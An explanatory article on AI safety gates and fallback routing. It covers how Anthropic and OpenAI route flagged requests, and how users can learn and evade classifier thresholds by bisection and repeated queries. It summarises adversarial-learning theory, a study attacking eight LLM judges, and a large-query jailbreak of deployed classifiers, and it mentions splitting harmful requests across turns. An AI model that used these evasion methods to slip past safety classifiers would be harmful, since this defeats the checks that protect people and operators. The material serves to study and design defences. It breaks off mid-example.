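# How users game AI safety gates over several turns, and how the gates can be defended

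## What is a response-routing policy, and what do users see of it?

A response-routing policy is the set of rules an AI service uses to choose a response based on the result of an automated safety check. Companies that offer large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, train those models to refuse dangerous requests. Many also run a smaller program alongside the model to look for signs of misuse. Such a check is called a *gate* if it determines whether a request or response goes through unchanged. If the gate flags nothing, the user gets the ordinary answer. Otherwise, the service can refuse, check more closely, or have another model answer, usually a less capable one. Switching to another model is called *fallback*.

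Fallback to a weaker model exists because a flat refusal denies help to defenders when attackers could use the same knowledge. Someone looking for flaws in software may want to repair or exploit them, and the wording of the request often doesn't show which. A weaker model can help with the repair while adding little to what an attacker could get elsewhere.

Gates make mistakes, and users can learn from a gate's decisions. A person with a harmful aim may find out roughly what a gate allows and then pursue the aim over several turns (a *turn* is one user message and its reply), each mild enough to pass. How well this works depends a good deal on what the gate takes as input and how much the user can see of its workings.

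### From request to response

A hypothetical service has a single gate. A classifier, a model trained to sort text into categories, reads each user message and gives it a *score* between 0 and 1, with higher scores for riskier-looking text. The service compares the score with two *thresholds*, the values at which the gate acts. Below 0.3, the main model answers. From 0.3 to just under 0.8, the service holds the request for a slower, more thorough classifier, which either releases it or sends it to a weaker model. At 0.8 or above, the service blocks the request and shows a notice.

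A question about how vaccines work might score 0.04 and get an immediate answer. A request to explain a published software flaw might score 0.45 and go to review, and a request for working ransomware might score 0.95. The score reflects how closely a text resembles the risky examples in the classifier's training data. It doesn't measure intent, so a security teacher and a thief who type the same words get the same score.

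Say that 10,000 requests arrive in a day and that 100 of them are harmful. The gate might sort them like this:

| | Answer | Review | Block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9,900 harmless requests | 9,500 | 360 | 40 |
| 100 harmful requests | 10 | 30 | 60 |

A *false positive* is a harmless request that the gate flags. Counting review as a flag, there are 400 here, about 4% of harmless requests. A missed case is a harmful request that the gate passes without a flag, and there are 10. Harmless requests far outnumber harmful ones, so even with a false positive rate of about 4%, 400 of the 490 flags fall on harmless requests.

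If the operator lowers the bottom threshold from 0.3 to 0.2, the gate might catch 5 of the 10 missed cases but flag another 600 harmless requests, or 120 for each additional harmful one caught. An operator who fears a catastrophe may accept this many false alarms. Moving a threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. To reduce both, the operator has to build a classifier whose scores separate harmful from harmless text more cleanly. An outsider who sees only that the gate flags fewer requests can't tell whether the operator improved the classifier or raised the threshold.

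### The published rules for Claude Fable

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and described it in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) as more capable than any model it had previously made generally available. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, and at launch only a small number of vetted partners could use it. The gate therefore accounts for much of the difference between the two products.

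Anthropic's help article *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, which in October 2026 covered Fable 5 and its successor 5.1, lists four kinds of request that Anthropic's classifiers flag. The company's developer guide, *Refusals and fallback*, gives the label for each kind on the API, the interface through which other companies' programs use the model. It also gives a fifth label for the rest of the usage policy.

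| Flagged category | Label on the API | Model that answers instead |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity, such as building exploits or malware | `cyber` | Opus 4.8 |
| Dual-use biology and chemistry, such as virology, toxicology and drug design | `bio` | Opus 5 |
| Distillation, including attempts to extract the model's reasoning | `reasoning_extraction` | None recommended on the API |
| A narrow set of tasks in building frontier language models | `frontier_llm` | Opus 4.8, as announced in June 2026 |
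| Other areas of the usage policy | `general_harms` | Not specified |

Opus is Anthropic's next most capable line of models. "Dual-use" means useful for both good and harm, and distillation means training another model on Claude's outputs. Not all the categories concern physical danger or crime. For example, Anthropic tells developers that `frontier_llm` covers help with competing AI models, which its commercial terms restrict. Fortune (2026) reported that this safeguard at first weakened answers without the user's knowledge. Anthropic made it visible after an outcry, which the programmer Simon Willison recorded.

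Anthropic's two accounts of how distillation requests are handled don't quite match. The help article groups them with requests that are meant to fall back to an Opus model. On the API, they have no recommended fallback, so the refusal stands and the developer has to change the prompt.

When a request is flagged in the Claude apps, the conversation switches to Opus. The user sees a notice of the switch, and a label on the response names the model that wrote it. Opus stays selected for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back. If users turn off automatic switching, a flag pauses the conversation instead, and they can edit the message or manually send it to a less capable model. Opus has its own safeguards, which can also block the request.

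On the API, the developer's program receives the same event as an ordinary response with HTTP status 200, the code for success. Its *stop reason*, the field that records why the output ended, is "refusal". A second field gives the category and a short explanation, or leaves both empty if no named category fits. Claude can also decline a request without any classifier. Anthropic notes in its billing guide that both events carry the same stop reason, and that the category shows which classifier acted. A refusal may come before any output or partway through an answer, because the classifiers check both the user's request and the model's answer.

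Developers have to turn on fallback themselves. They can let Anthropic choose the model by category or name up to three models of their own. Anthropic's *Fallback credit* lists Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 as the options for Fable 5 and 5.1. The response names the model that answered and marks where the handover happened.

### What has changed since October

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The main routes are the same as in October. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* product page, flagged cybersecurity requests still go to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests to Opus 5. The rate at which the gate flags requests has changed a good deal, and more than once.

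When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it deliberately blocked almost all biology queries. At the end of June, after Amazon researchers had reported a way round the cybersecurity safeguards, it added a stricter classifier and acknowledged that this would flag more routine coding and debugging. In August, Anthropic announced in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that a new classifier had cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. For Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) put the reductions at 85% for medical and biology questions and, for some users, roughly 60% per session for cybersecurity. The biology figure may well be the August improvement counted again, so multiplying the two could overstate the drop. Fable 5.2 then had about 55% fewer blocks than 5.1 in early testing, with cybersecurity blocks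 down by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

These percentages count all flags, including correct ones, so they are not false-positive rates. They also don't show how many harmful requests now get through. By Anthropic's own assessment, the safeguards of 5.2 are as robust as those of 5.1. The company explained the August update in more detail. It said it rewrote the rules that the classifier learns from, specified detailed exceptions for benign uses, retrained the classifier, and checked that it still generally triggered on harmful and dual-use research. By that account, the drop in flags came at least partly from a better classifier, not just a higher threshold.

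Many of the remaining false positives are deliberate. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", which means that Anthropic sets the classifiers to trigger on some requests it knows are probably benign, so a request must look very clearly safe to pass. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. In the invented policy above, the larger margin corresponds to the move from 0.3 to 0.2. Anthropic argues that the margin also makes attacks less effective, because someone who gets slightly past the boundary usually reaches only the harmless requests just inside it.

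Anthropic's August post defines a false positive as a classifier firing on content that is out of scope, meaning outside the topics it intends to restrict. Virology research is in scope, so when a harmless vaccine researcher's question falls back to Opus 5, the researcher gets a worse answer but the gate has worked correctly by this definition. A drop in false positives therefore doesn't mean that such researchers will be interrupted less often. Anthropic explains that it draws the scope this wide because making live vaccines requires growing the pathogen they protect against, and because a malicious actor can present dangerous work as ordinary research.

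### ChatGPT's safety router

OpenAI's ChatGPT has used a different policy. In early September 2025, OpenAI announced that it would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model (one that works through a problem at length before answering), whichever model the user had picked. Later that month Nick Turley, who led ChatGPT, confirmed that OpenAI had begun testing the system. He said that ChatGPT switched models temporarily, one message at a time, and would tell users which model was active if they asked. Many people who had chosen GPT-4o, an older model with a devoted following, were angry when another model answered them.

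OpenAI was moving flagged messages to a model it thought would handle them more carefully, whereas Anthropic moves them to one that can do less damage. ChatGPT's users had to ask which model they were talking to, while Fable's users get a notice each time a message is moved. Turley was describing ChatGPT in autumn 2025, and OpenAI has released several generations of models since then, so ChatGPT may route messages differently in late 2026.

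### What "per-turn" can mean

A router that makes a fresh decision on every message can still take earlier messages into account. "Message by message" makes it sound as if the router looked at only one message, but OpenAI had also said that its router chose between models based on the context of the conversation. The phrase "per-turn" causes the same confusion, because people use it for how often a check runs, how much it reads, and whether it keeps any record between runs.

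Suppose the second message of a conversation scored 0.28, just under the hypothetical threshold of 0.3, and the user is now writing the eighth. A gate that reads only the newest message has no information about the second. A gate that reads the whole conversation has the second message's text, but without a memory it doesn't have the score and must assess the conversation from scratch each time. Another gate might keep a running total of scores and never reread the earlier messages. If the user opens a new conversation, only a record that spans conversations would connect the two.

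Fable's gate runs on every request and checks everything the model reads, including the latest message, stored memory, files, web search results and material from connected services. Text the user never typed can therefore trigger a block. Earlier turns count too. Anthropic warns in its help article that users who switch back to Fable may trigger another fallback if the original request is still in the conversation.

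Anthropic has not published whether the classifier can combine evidence from across the conversation history. It might be able to flag eight mild messages for what they amount to together, or it might react only when a single passage looks bad by itself. For harm spread over many messages, a *per-turn check* is one that judges each turn without considering what the earlier turns add up to, even if it has access to the full transcript.

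One small part of how routing remembers a conversation is public. After a fallback, the API records which model served the conversation and sends later requests that include fallback straight to that model, which avoids a predictable second refusal. Anthropic calls this sticky routing. The record lasts for about an hour and contains the model's name and a hash (a fingerprint computed from the conversation so far), but not the messages themselves or a running estimate of risk.

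Help Net Security reports that the safeguards of Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 monitor usage across multiple requests for patterns of misuse, and by default Anthropic keeps data from Fable models for 30 days for safety monitoring. *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, which covers the similar gates on Opus 5 and 5.5, lists "account trust signals" among the things Anthropic is taking into account to block fewer legitimate requests. If such signals affect the gate's decisions, two people could send identical text to the same model and be treated differently. Anthropic does not explain there what the signals are or how much they count.

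### What stays out of sight

Users of Fable can look up the flagged categories, many examples of them, and the main fallback models, but not the numbers behind the decisions. Anthropic illustrates the classifier's boundary with diagrams that run from benign requests to harmful ones, but gives no scores or thresholds. Its August post describes the rewritten rules for the biology classifier without reproducing them. It reports reductions in blocking only in relative terms, without counts of harmless and harmful requests, so outsiders can't calculate an error rate like the 4% in the invented example.

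The notice in the app and the refusal on the API also omit the score. A user whose request passed cannot see whether it cleared the threshold easily or narrowly, because Fable answers in both cases.

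## How can a threshold be learned from the gate's own decisions?

A user who can't see the score can still see what the service did with the request. If the gate passes one message and flags a slightly different one, the threshold lies between their scores. Each decision gives the user at most one *bit*, the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers seemed equally likely beforehand. If the user is 99% sure that a message will pass, the decision gives less than a tenth of a bit on average.

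### Halving the range

In the simplest case, the user can choose the score of each trial directly, anywhere from 0 to 1, and the gate flags every trial at or above an unknown threshold. The best trial is then the midpoint of the range where the threshold could still lie. A flag puts the threshold in the lower half and a pass puts it in the upper half. Suppose the threshold is 0.3, as in the hypothetical service described earlier, and count review as a flag:

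| Trial | Score tried | Decision | Range left for the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | Flag | 0 to 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.250 | Pass | 0.250 to 0.500 |
| 3 | 0.375 | Flag | 0.250 to 0.375 |
| 4 | 0.313 | Flag | 0.250 to 0.313 |
| 5 | 0.281 | Pass | 0.281 to 0.313 |
| 6 | 0.297 | Pass | 0.297 to 0.313 |
| 7 | 0.305 | Flag | 0.297 to 0.305 |

Seven trials shrink the range to 1/128 of its original width, which is just under 0.01. The number of trials needed is log₂(starting width ÷ tolerated width), rounded up. Here log₂(1 ÷ 0.01) is about 6.6, which rounds up to seven. Three more trials would place the threshold within 0.001. According to *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2012), no method can guarantee the same precision in fewer trials.

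The gate flags about half of the trials in this search, four out of seven in this example, because each trial splits the range in half. Raising the score from 0.01 in steps of 0.01 would take 30 trials but trigger only one flag, so an operator who counts only flags can't tell how much a user has learned.

The method also relies on consistent decisions. If the gate makes a mistake on an early trial, the search goes into the wrong half and the remaining trials can't correct this. With a 5% chance of error on each trial, all seven decisions are correct only about 70% of the time. The user can repeat trials to guard against this, but this leads to more flags.

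### Why text is harder

Many real gates compute a score of this kind. All the classifiers trained for *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) end in a sigmoid, a function that turns the network's output into a number between 0 and 1. The paper gives two thresholds for them. One maximises the sum of the share of harmful texts the classifier flags and the share of harmless texts it passes. The other, which the paper calls pessimistic, is the lowest score of any known harmful example. If that score is 0.22, the threshold is 0.22, however many harmless texts score higher. The classifier then flags every known harmful example, though it may still miss new ones.

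A user of such a gate submits messages without seeing their scores and can't choose to test a score of 0.5. After a flag, they don't know whether the message scored 0.31 or 0.99, so they can't work out a midpoint to try next.

A user also has no single variable to adjust, because two messages can differ in topic, wording, length, amount of detail and stated purpose. Each difference may raise or lower the score by an unknown amount, and the effect of one may depend on the others.

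Finally, an edit that lowers the score may also make the request useless to the user. Someone who wants working ransomware can instead ask how ransomware spreads between computers. The gate may well pass that question, but the reply won't contain any ransomware. Anthropic's safety margin for Fable depends on this loss of usefulness. A user with a harmful aim therefore cares less about the exact threshold than about the most useful request that scores below it.

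### Learning enough to evade

*Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) treats that search as a mathematical problem, with spam filters as the main example. The adversary can submit any example to a classifier and see whether the classifier flags it. Each submission is a *query*. The adversary starts with one flagged and one unflagged example, and has an ideal example in mind, such as the email that would sell the most.

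A cost function measures how much usefulness an altered example has lost compared with the ideal one. In the version that Lowd and Meek study, the cost is a sum over features, which in a spam filter might be the words of an email:

a(x) = Σ aᵢ |xᵢ − xᵢ*|

Here xᵢ is the value of feature i in the altered example, xᵢ* is its value in the ideal one, and aᵢ is the cost of changing it. In an advertisement, aᵢ would be higher for removing the product's name than for removing most other words.

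The *minimal adversarial cost* is the lowest cost of any example that the classifier doesn't flag. Lowd and Meek call a family of classifiers learnable if an algorithm can always find an unflagged example at that cost using a number of queries that grows polynomially, like n², rather than exponentially, like 2ⁿ. The query count may depend on the number of features and on the lengths of the descriptions of the classifier and the two starting examples. A looser version accepts any cost within a fixed factor of the minimum. Neither version requires the adversary to predict the classifier's decisions on other examples.

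Their main results concern linear classifiers, which multiply each feature by a weight, add up the results and flag the example if the sum exceeds a threshold. If the features can take any numerical value, the adversary can get as close to the minimal cost as desired, because the lowest-cost way to get under the threshold changes only one feature. Suppose the sum has to fall by 6. One feature lowers it by 3 per unit of change and costs 1 per unit, while another lowers it by 4 and costs 2. Using only the first costs 2, using only the second costs 3, and any mixture costs something in between. Once the adversary has estimated the weights, it can pick the best feature and find how far to change it by repeated halving, as before.

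Features that are only present or absent, such as words, are harder. Lowd and Meek prove that even finding out whether a given feature can change the decision is NP-complete, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. Yet if all changes count equally, an adversary with only partial knowledge of the classifier can still find an unflagged example using at most twice the minimum number of changes.

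Lowd and Meek tested this on two spam filters trained on 500,000 hand-labelled Hotmail messages. Over half the time, the simulated spammer found a message within 17% of the minimal cost, and the worst result was 50% above it. The median number of queries ranged from about 9,000 to 261,000, far more than seven, depending on the filter and on how many words the spammer could change. Lowd and Meek had designed their algorithm to be easy to analyse, and they expected that knowledge of spam could reduce the number considerably. However, these figures exclude the runs in which the spammer never found a single word that changed the filter's decision, which made up 16% of runs against one filter and 28% against the other.

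An adversary can't search some classifiers efficiently. Lowd and Meek describe one that passes only two inputs, one useful to the adversary and one not. An adversary who starts with the useless input can find the other only by luck or by trying an exponential number of possibilities. A gate this strict would also be useless to legitimate users, because it would block almost all their requests.

Nelson and colleagues extended the theory to *convex-inducing* classifiers, in which either the flagged examples or the unflagged ones form a convex set. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, as in a ball but not a ring. Linear classifiers qualify, and so does a detector that flags everything outside a ball drawn around normal activity.

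The number of queries needed to reconstruct such a classifier's whole boundary can grow exponentially with the number of features. Evading the classifier can take far fewer, because the adversary needs only one good unflagged example. If the flagged set is convex and the size of a change is summed across features as above, Nelson and colleagues prove that the number of queries needed for evasion is at most proportional to L + D√L, where D is the number of features and L is the number of halving steps. For 1,000 features and seven steps, that suggests a few thousand queries. They also prove that no method can guarantee success with fewer queries than there are features, which here means at least 1,000.

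A polynomial number of queries can still be too many in practice. If the unflagged set is the convex one, the method needs on the order of D⁵ queries, which is 10¹⁵ for 1,000 features. How the adversary measures lost usefulness matters even more, because it can determine whether the same gate can be evaded efficiently. Suppose the flagged set is convex, but the adversary measures lost usefulness by straight-line distance from the ideal example instead of by a sum of separate changes. Guaranteeing a result within twice the minimum loss then takes at least (4/3)^((D−2)/2) queries in the worst case, which is more than 10⁶² for 1,000 features.

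### Which assumptions fail for language models

Both papers assume that the adversary knows the features and can submit any combination of them. This is roughly true of a filter that looks at which words an email contains. But a gate built on a language model uses numbers that the network computes from the whole text, and users can't set those numbers directly. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that a real adversary has to submit actual emails, and that it's generally difficult to work backwards from a desired set of features to an email that has them.

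There is also no guarantee that the texts a language-model gate flags, or those it passes, form a convex set. It isn't even clear what the midpoint between two messages would be.

Lowd and Meek's cost function adds up the costs of separate changes, which suits spam better than requests for information. Changing "how" to "why" alters one word but can remove everything a harmful user wanted. The function also covers only a single submission, so it can overstate what a user loses by changing a request in a conversation. A user who removes half of a request to get it past the gate can ask for the other half in the next turn.

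The theory also assumes that the classifier doesn't change during the search and always gives the same answer to the same input. Anthropic changed Fable's classifiers several times between June and November 2026, so a boundary learned in June could have been wrong by September. Lowd and Meek left open whether the knowledge needed to defeat a classifier today would be useful tomorrow. An operator could also make the decisions partly random. According to *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (2017), later theoretical work found that a defender's best policy tends to be either to randomise uniformly, ignoring accuracy, or not to randomise at all. A public chatbot can hardly block and answer requests at random, so its operator is left with not randomising.

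A rule that covers a whole conversation isn't necessarily harder to learn than one that covers a single message. *Reflections and Fragments* (2026) considers a monitor that has to act once all the fragments in a secret set have appeared. An exact monitor needs twice as many states for each fragment added to the set, so a set of 20 requires over a million. But someone who knows the full list of possible fragments can recover the secret set efficiently from labelled conversations, by ruling out any fragment missing from a flagged one. An operator therefore can't rely on a monitor's complexity to keep its rule secret, though real monitors may still be hard to learn because ordinary language has no full list of possible fragments.

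### Eight judges under one policy

*Same Attack, Different Judge* (Li, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) compares how well eight current gates withstand attack when given the same inputs: five general language models prompted to act as safety judges, two small classifiers from Meta, and Jev, from TypeSafe AI. Jev doesn't write text. A developer gives it fixed questions, and it returns a probability for each answer. The researchers used four tasks, including moderating user requests and detecting phishing emails, and tried fifty attack variants. They made 64,478 calls, with 100 cases per condition in most tests.

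The routing policy came from TypeSafe's public guide for developers. For each request, the judge estimates the probability of several hazards, such as a request for help with a crime, and rates the severity of the possible harm from 0 to 3. A probability of at least 0.35 sends the request to review, and a probability of at least 0.70 blocks it. A severity of 2 or more turns a review into a block. Medical questions and signs of self-harm have their own routes. A request with a probability of 0.5 goes to review if its severity is 1.4, but is blocked if its severity is 2.3. A user who sees only the block can't tell whether the probability or the severity caused it.

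To measure how far a request lies from the line, Li and colleagues define its *margin*:

margin = max(highest hazard probability − 0.70, severity − 2.0)

The margin is how far the strongest signal is above its threshold. A request with a probability of 0.78 and a severity of 2.6 exceeds the thresholds of 0.7 and 2 by 0.08 and 0.6, so its margin is 0.6. Lowering the probability to 0.6 wouldn't prevent a block, because the severity would still turn the review into one. A request with a negative margin may still go to review instead of being answered, unless its probability is below 0.35.

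Of the 79 harmful requests that Jev flagged in a public test set, only 5 scored within 0.2 of the threshold. Li and colleagues needed more borderline cases for one experiment, so they turned to a second test set, whose short, blunt requests they expected to score closer to the threshold. Those requests were farther from it, at an average distance of 0.87 compared with 0.71 for the first set. The researchers concluded that finding borderline requests would require knowing in advance how Jev scores them. If people who can read the scores have trouble guessing where the threshold lies, ordinary users will probably find it harder still. And for most requests in the first set, learning the threshold to within 0.01 would help little, because the request would have to change a great deal to get under it.

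Without any attack, the six judges that could answer all the policy's questions performed like this on request moderation:

| Judge | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged | Decisions that changed on an identical repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 79% | 27% | 1.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 79% | 15% | 7.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 81% | 17% | 5.5% |
| GLM-5.3 | 88% | 12% | 5.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 81% | 9% | 4.8% |
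| GLM-5.1 | 89% | 12% | 8.6% |

The test set pairs its harmless requests with the harmful ones, so these false-positive rates would probably be lower on everyday traffic. The theory assumes a perfectly consistent classifier, and the last column shows how far each judge departs from that. Jev's severity score changed on 75% of repeats but rarely crossed a threshold, so its decision usually stayed the same. Someone learning from the decisions alone would therefore not see most of that noise.

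How well the judges resisted attack depended on the task. On request moderation, the best attack turned 56% of GPT-6 Astra's flags into passes, but only 9% of Jev's. Li and colleagues caution that some of these passes may have been correct, since the altered messages asked for less than the originals. On phishing emails, the best attack on Jev made it pass 29% of the emails it had flagged, and one of Meta's classifiers missed 62% of those it had caught before.

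In the experiment closest to the halving problem, Li and colleagues gave an automated search up to eight queries per request. The search changed each request step by step and kept the changes that moved the judge toward a pass. They ran it on the 50 flagged requests nearest each judge's block threshold, once with the judge's probabilities as feedback and once with only the routed action.

| Feedback | Successes against Jev | Successes against GPT-6 Astra |
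|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | 5 of 50 | 11 of 50 |
| Routed action only | 4 of 50 | 14 of 50 |

Hiding the probabilities didn't make the search fail more often overall, but successful searches against Jev needed a median of six queries instead of four. The search found passing requests without locating any threshold, which supports the theory's claim that an adversary can evade a classifier without reconstructing its boundary. These results are weak evidence about whether hiding scores helps, because the samples are small and the probabilities GPT-6 Astra wrote into its answers may not reflect its real confidence well. Some searches against GPT-6 Astra may also have succeeded because it sometimes changes its decision when a request is repeated.

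The experiment also doesn't settle which judge is safer. Li and colleagues say that the gap between Jev and GPT-6 Astra in the search with probabilities could be due to chance. They also say that the search mostly used changes taken from attacks known to work on language-model judges, which favours Jev. Jev's speed helps an attacker, since the whole search took about 200 seconds against Jev and about 1,600 against GPT-6 Astra. Every test used a single turn, so the results don't show what an attacker could gain by spreading a request over a conversation.

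Using far more queries, testers at the UK's AI Security Institute got past classifiers deployed by Anthropic and OpenAI with only pass-or-block feedback. The institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reports about 660,000 queries for Anthropic's classifiers and 800,000 for OpenAI's. The OpenAI tests ran on accounts exempt from the bans that repeated flags would probably have triggered.

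## Does publishing the policy make it easier to game?

Publishing a gate's exact rule would save attackers the many queries they now need to learn it. But the operator could choose a rule that still works once everyone knows it. Strategic classification, a branch of machine learning theory, studies how to choose such a rule when people change what they submit to satisfy the classifier.

### Choosing a threshold that users can see

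Children from homes with many books tend to do well at school, so a school could use the number of books to predict which applicants will succeed. If parents find out, they can buy books that nobody will read. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, use this example to introduce a game with two moves. First, the designer publishes a classifier f and commits to it. Then each user, who starts with an input x, submits the input y that gives the highest value of

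f(y) − c(x, y)

Here f(y) is 1 if the classifier accepts y and −1 if it rejects it, and c(x, y) is the cost of changing x into y. Moving from rejection to acceptance is therefore worth 2, so users change their input only if c(x, y) is less than 2. The designer wants the classifier to give each changed input the decision its original deserved, and so has to work out how users will respond before choosing f.

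The main drawback of rewording a request to get it past a gate is that the request becomes less useful to the user. Suppose a gate blocks requests that score 0.70 or more, and that this threshold would separate harmful from harmless requests well if nobody reworded them. Suppose also that users can lower a score by up to 0.15 before the lost usefulness outweighs the benefit of passing. Once users know the threshold, someone with a harmful request at 0.80 can reword it to score 0.65 and get an answer. A designer who foresees this sets the threshold at 0.55, so that requests that started at 0.70 or higher are still blocked after rewording.

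The stricter threshold affects harmless requests too. If 2% of a million harmless requests score between 0.55 and 0.70, the gate now blocks 20,000 more of them. In the formal model, these users also reword their requests. Someone whose request scores 0.60 lowers the score slightly and passes, so the gate makes the same decisions as it would have at 0.70 with no rewording. Real users with harmless requests may not know what to change, or may not bother, in which case those 20,000 requests stay blocked.

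The designer also has to know how much users lose by rewording a request. Hardt and colleagues give an efficient method for *separable* costs, where each input has its own value and the cost of switching is the difference between the two values, as with buying 50 extra books. For costs in general, they prove that even approximating the best rule is NP-hard. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) adds that no efficient method can always find even a local optimum, a rule that no small change would improve, unless the complexity classes P and PLS are equal. The cost of rewording a chat message probably isn't separable, because it depends on what the user wanted. A general explanation of how ransomware spreads is ideal for a student but useless to someone who wanted the program.

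An approximate rule may still help. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, with a cost function that only roughly matched what spammers lose by changing a message. The method outperformed a standard classifier even when there was little gaming.

### Who pays for the stricter threshold

In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) measure the burden such a rule places on the people it should accept. They define *social burden* as the least effort or expense each deserving person would need to be accepted, averaged over all such people. They prove that, under fairly broad assumptions, making a classifier more accurate against gaming than the ordinary threshold increases the social burden. In the invented example, a harmless user at 0.60 used to get an answer without rewording the request,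 but now has to reword it or go without an answer.

The designer can stop partway, for instance at 0.62, and accept some gaming in return for a lighter burden. Milli and colleagues also suggest tightening a rule gradually, because users need time to learn it. They cite self-published romance authors who used private chat groups to trade tips on gaming Amazon's book recommendations.

The burden is heavier for a group whose deserving members start with worse scores or find it harder to change them. In a sample of 301,536 American credit scores, Milli and colleagues found that black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid theirs. When they assumed a fixed cost for each point of improvement, the gap in burden between the groups widened with every increase in the lending threshold.

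The same reasoning applies to safety gates, though they didn't study them. Virologists and security engineers use risky-looking words all day, and many of their harmless requests would therefore score between 0.55 and 0.70. People asking for recipes wouldn't notice that the threshold had moved.

### The price of opacity

An operator could try to avoid this burden by keeping the rule secret and leaving the threshold at 0.70. Hardt and colleagues don't consider secrecy a robust solution, because details leak and outsiders can often learn the rule from its decisions. They acknowledge that a classifier may sometimes need secrecy to perform well.

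Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, examine a more cautious designer, who builds a classifier to withstand informed users and then hides it anyway. The users estimate the rule from other people's results and change their inputs to suit the estimate. The *price of opacity* is the increase in the classifier's error rate that results from hiding it:

price of opacity = err(f, f̂) − err(f, f)

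The first term is the error rate when users respond to their estimate f̂, and the second is the rate when they respond to the true rule f. If the difference is positive, the designer would make fewer mistakes by publishing the rule.

A small error in users' estimate of the threshold can have a large effect. Suppose the gate acts at 0.55 but users believe it acts at 0.60. A user at 0.57 expects to pass and changes nothing, while a user at 0.65 rewords the request until it scores 0.59. The gate blocks both, along with every other request that started between 0.55 and 0.70, a range three times as wide as the error. Each of the blocked requests, including all 20,000 harmless ones, could have passed if users had known the right number. An error in the other direction does less damage. If users believe the gate acts at 0.50, most lower their scores further than necessary and pass, and only those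 between 0.65 and 0.70 wrongly give up.

Ghalme and colleagues prove that hiding a classifier from users raises its error rate whenever the share of people whose result changes because of the secrecy is more than twice the error rate with informed users. Secrecy can also lower the error rate, if the people who fail because they misjudge the classifier are mostly people it should reject.

Ghalme and colleagues ran a simulation with a single feature, in which hiding the rule raised the error rate by about 50 percentage points when each user had seen only a few results. With about a hundred results, the users' estimates were nearly perfect, but the increase was still about 30 points. The researchers also used 20,222 loan applications from Prosper, an American lending platform, where the increase was about 9 points with few results and about 4 points with 4,096. With few results, the hidden rule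 rejected roughly half of the creditworthy applicants whom an open rule would have approved. One applicant would have qualified without changing her application, but she changed it because nearly all her contacts on the platform had been refused, and as a result she was refused too.

These results support openness less strongly for a safety gate than for a lender. In this model, hiding a given rule changes results only for people who would have passed if it were published and now fail, so the only harm is wrongful refusals. A lender loses business with each refusal, but an operator worried about biological weapons may accept thousands of them to stop one dangerous request. The model also gives each user a single attempt, whereas chat users can try again.

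Part of the problem is that the designer doesn't know how users will respond to a hidden rule. Ghalme and colleagues show that a designer who does know can again learn a nearly optimal rule. A chat operator can see how people reword their requests after a flag, so it may be better able to learn such a rule than a designer who has to guess.

### What a gate can keep secret

Cryptographers have long followed Auguste Kerckhoffs's principle that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. The principle is also useful when planning a gate. Users will find out which topics the gate covers and what happens after a flag, so its safety shouldn't depend on keeping either secret.

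The comparison with a cipher breaks down because a learned classifier has nothing equivalent to a key. A cipher's key is short and random, its owner can replace it easily, and a well-designed cipher reveals practically nothing about it in use. A classifier's rule is spread over many learned weights, each decision reveals a little of it, and changing it substantially means retraining. Anyone who obtained the weights could test rewordings in private, without the operator seeing any flags. A classifier also makes mistakes whether or not anyone knows about them, and secrecy only makes them harder to find.

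An operator therefore has to decide separately about several kinds of information, each of which helps different people.

| Information | Value to a harmless user | Value to someone probing the gate | Fable in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categories | Shows which topics may lead to a weaker model | Small, unless the rules are very detailed | Public, with examples |
| Reason for a flag | Helps the user reword or choose another model | Shows which classifier to get past | Category usually given on the API |
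| Threshold | Small without the score | Small without the score | Not public |
| Score of each request | Shows how close a request came | Shows whether a change helped | Not shown |

Someone who wants ransomware learns little from a policy that lists only broad categories, because they already know the request is prohibited. Publishing detailed rules is riskier, since a list of exceptions for legitimate work also suggests which pretexts to try.

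Telling users why a request was flagged gives them more information than just blocking it. If the gate can pass a request or flag it with one of five labels, each decision conveys at most log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits, compared with one bit if it can only pass or block. The reason also narrows down what the user has to change. This helps harmless users too, who might otherwise remove the wrong half of a request.

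Knowing the threshold is almost useless to users who can't see their score. Users who can see both are close to the fully informed users in Hardt and colleagues' model, though they may still not know how to lower the score. In the search against Jev described earlier, seeing the probabilities helped the attacker only a little.

### Random decisions

If a gate decided partly at random, the operator could publish the odds and users still wouldn't know how the next decision would turn out. The random draw would work somewhat like a cryptographic key, which stays secret even when the method is public.

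*The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) gives a small example. Half of the applicants are qualified and have a feature with the value 2, and the other half are unqualified and have the value 1. An applicant gains 1 by being accepted and loses 0.5 by changing a 1 into a 2. If a fixed rule accepts only applicants with a 2, all the unqualified applicants change their value and get in, so the rule is right about half of the applicants. Accepting everyone or rejecting everyone does no better.

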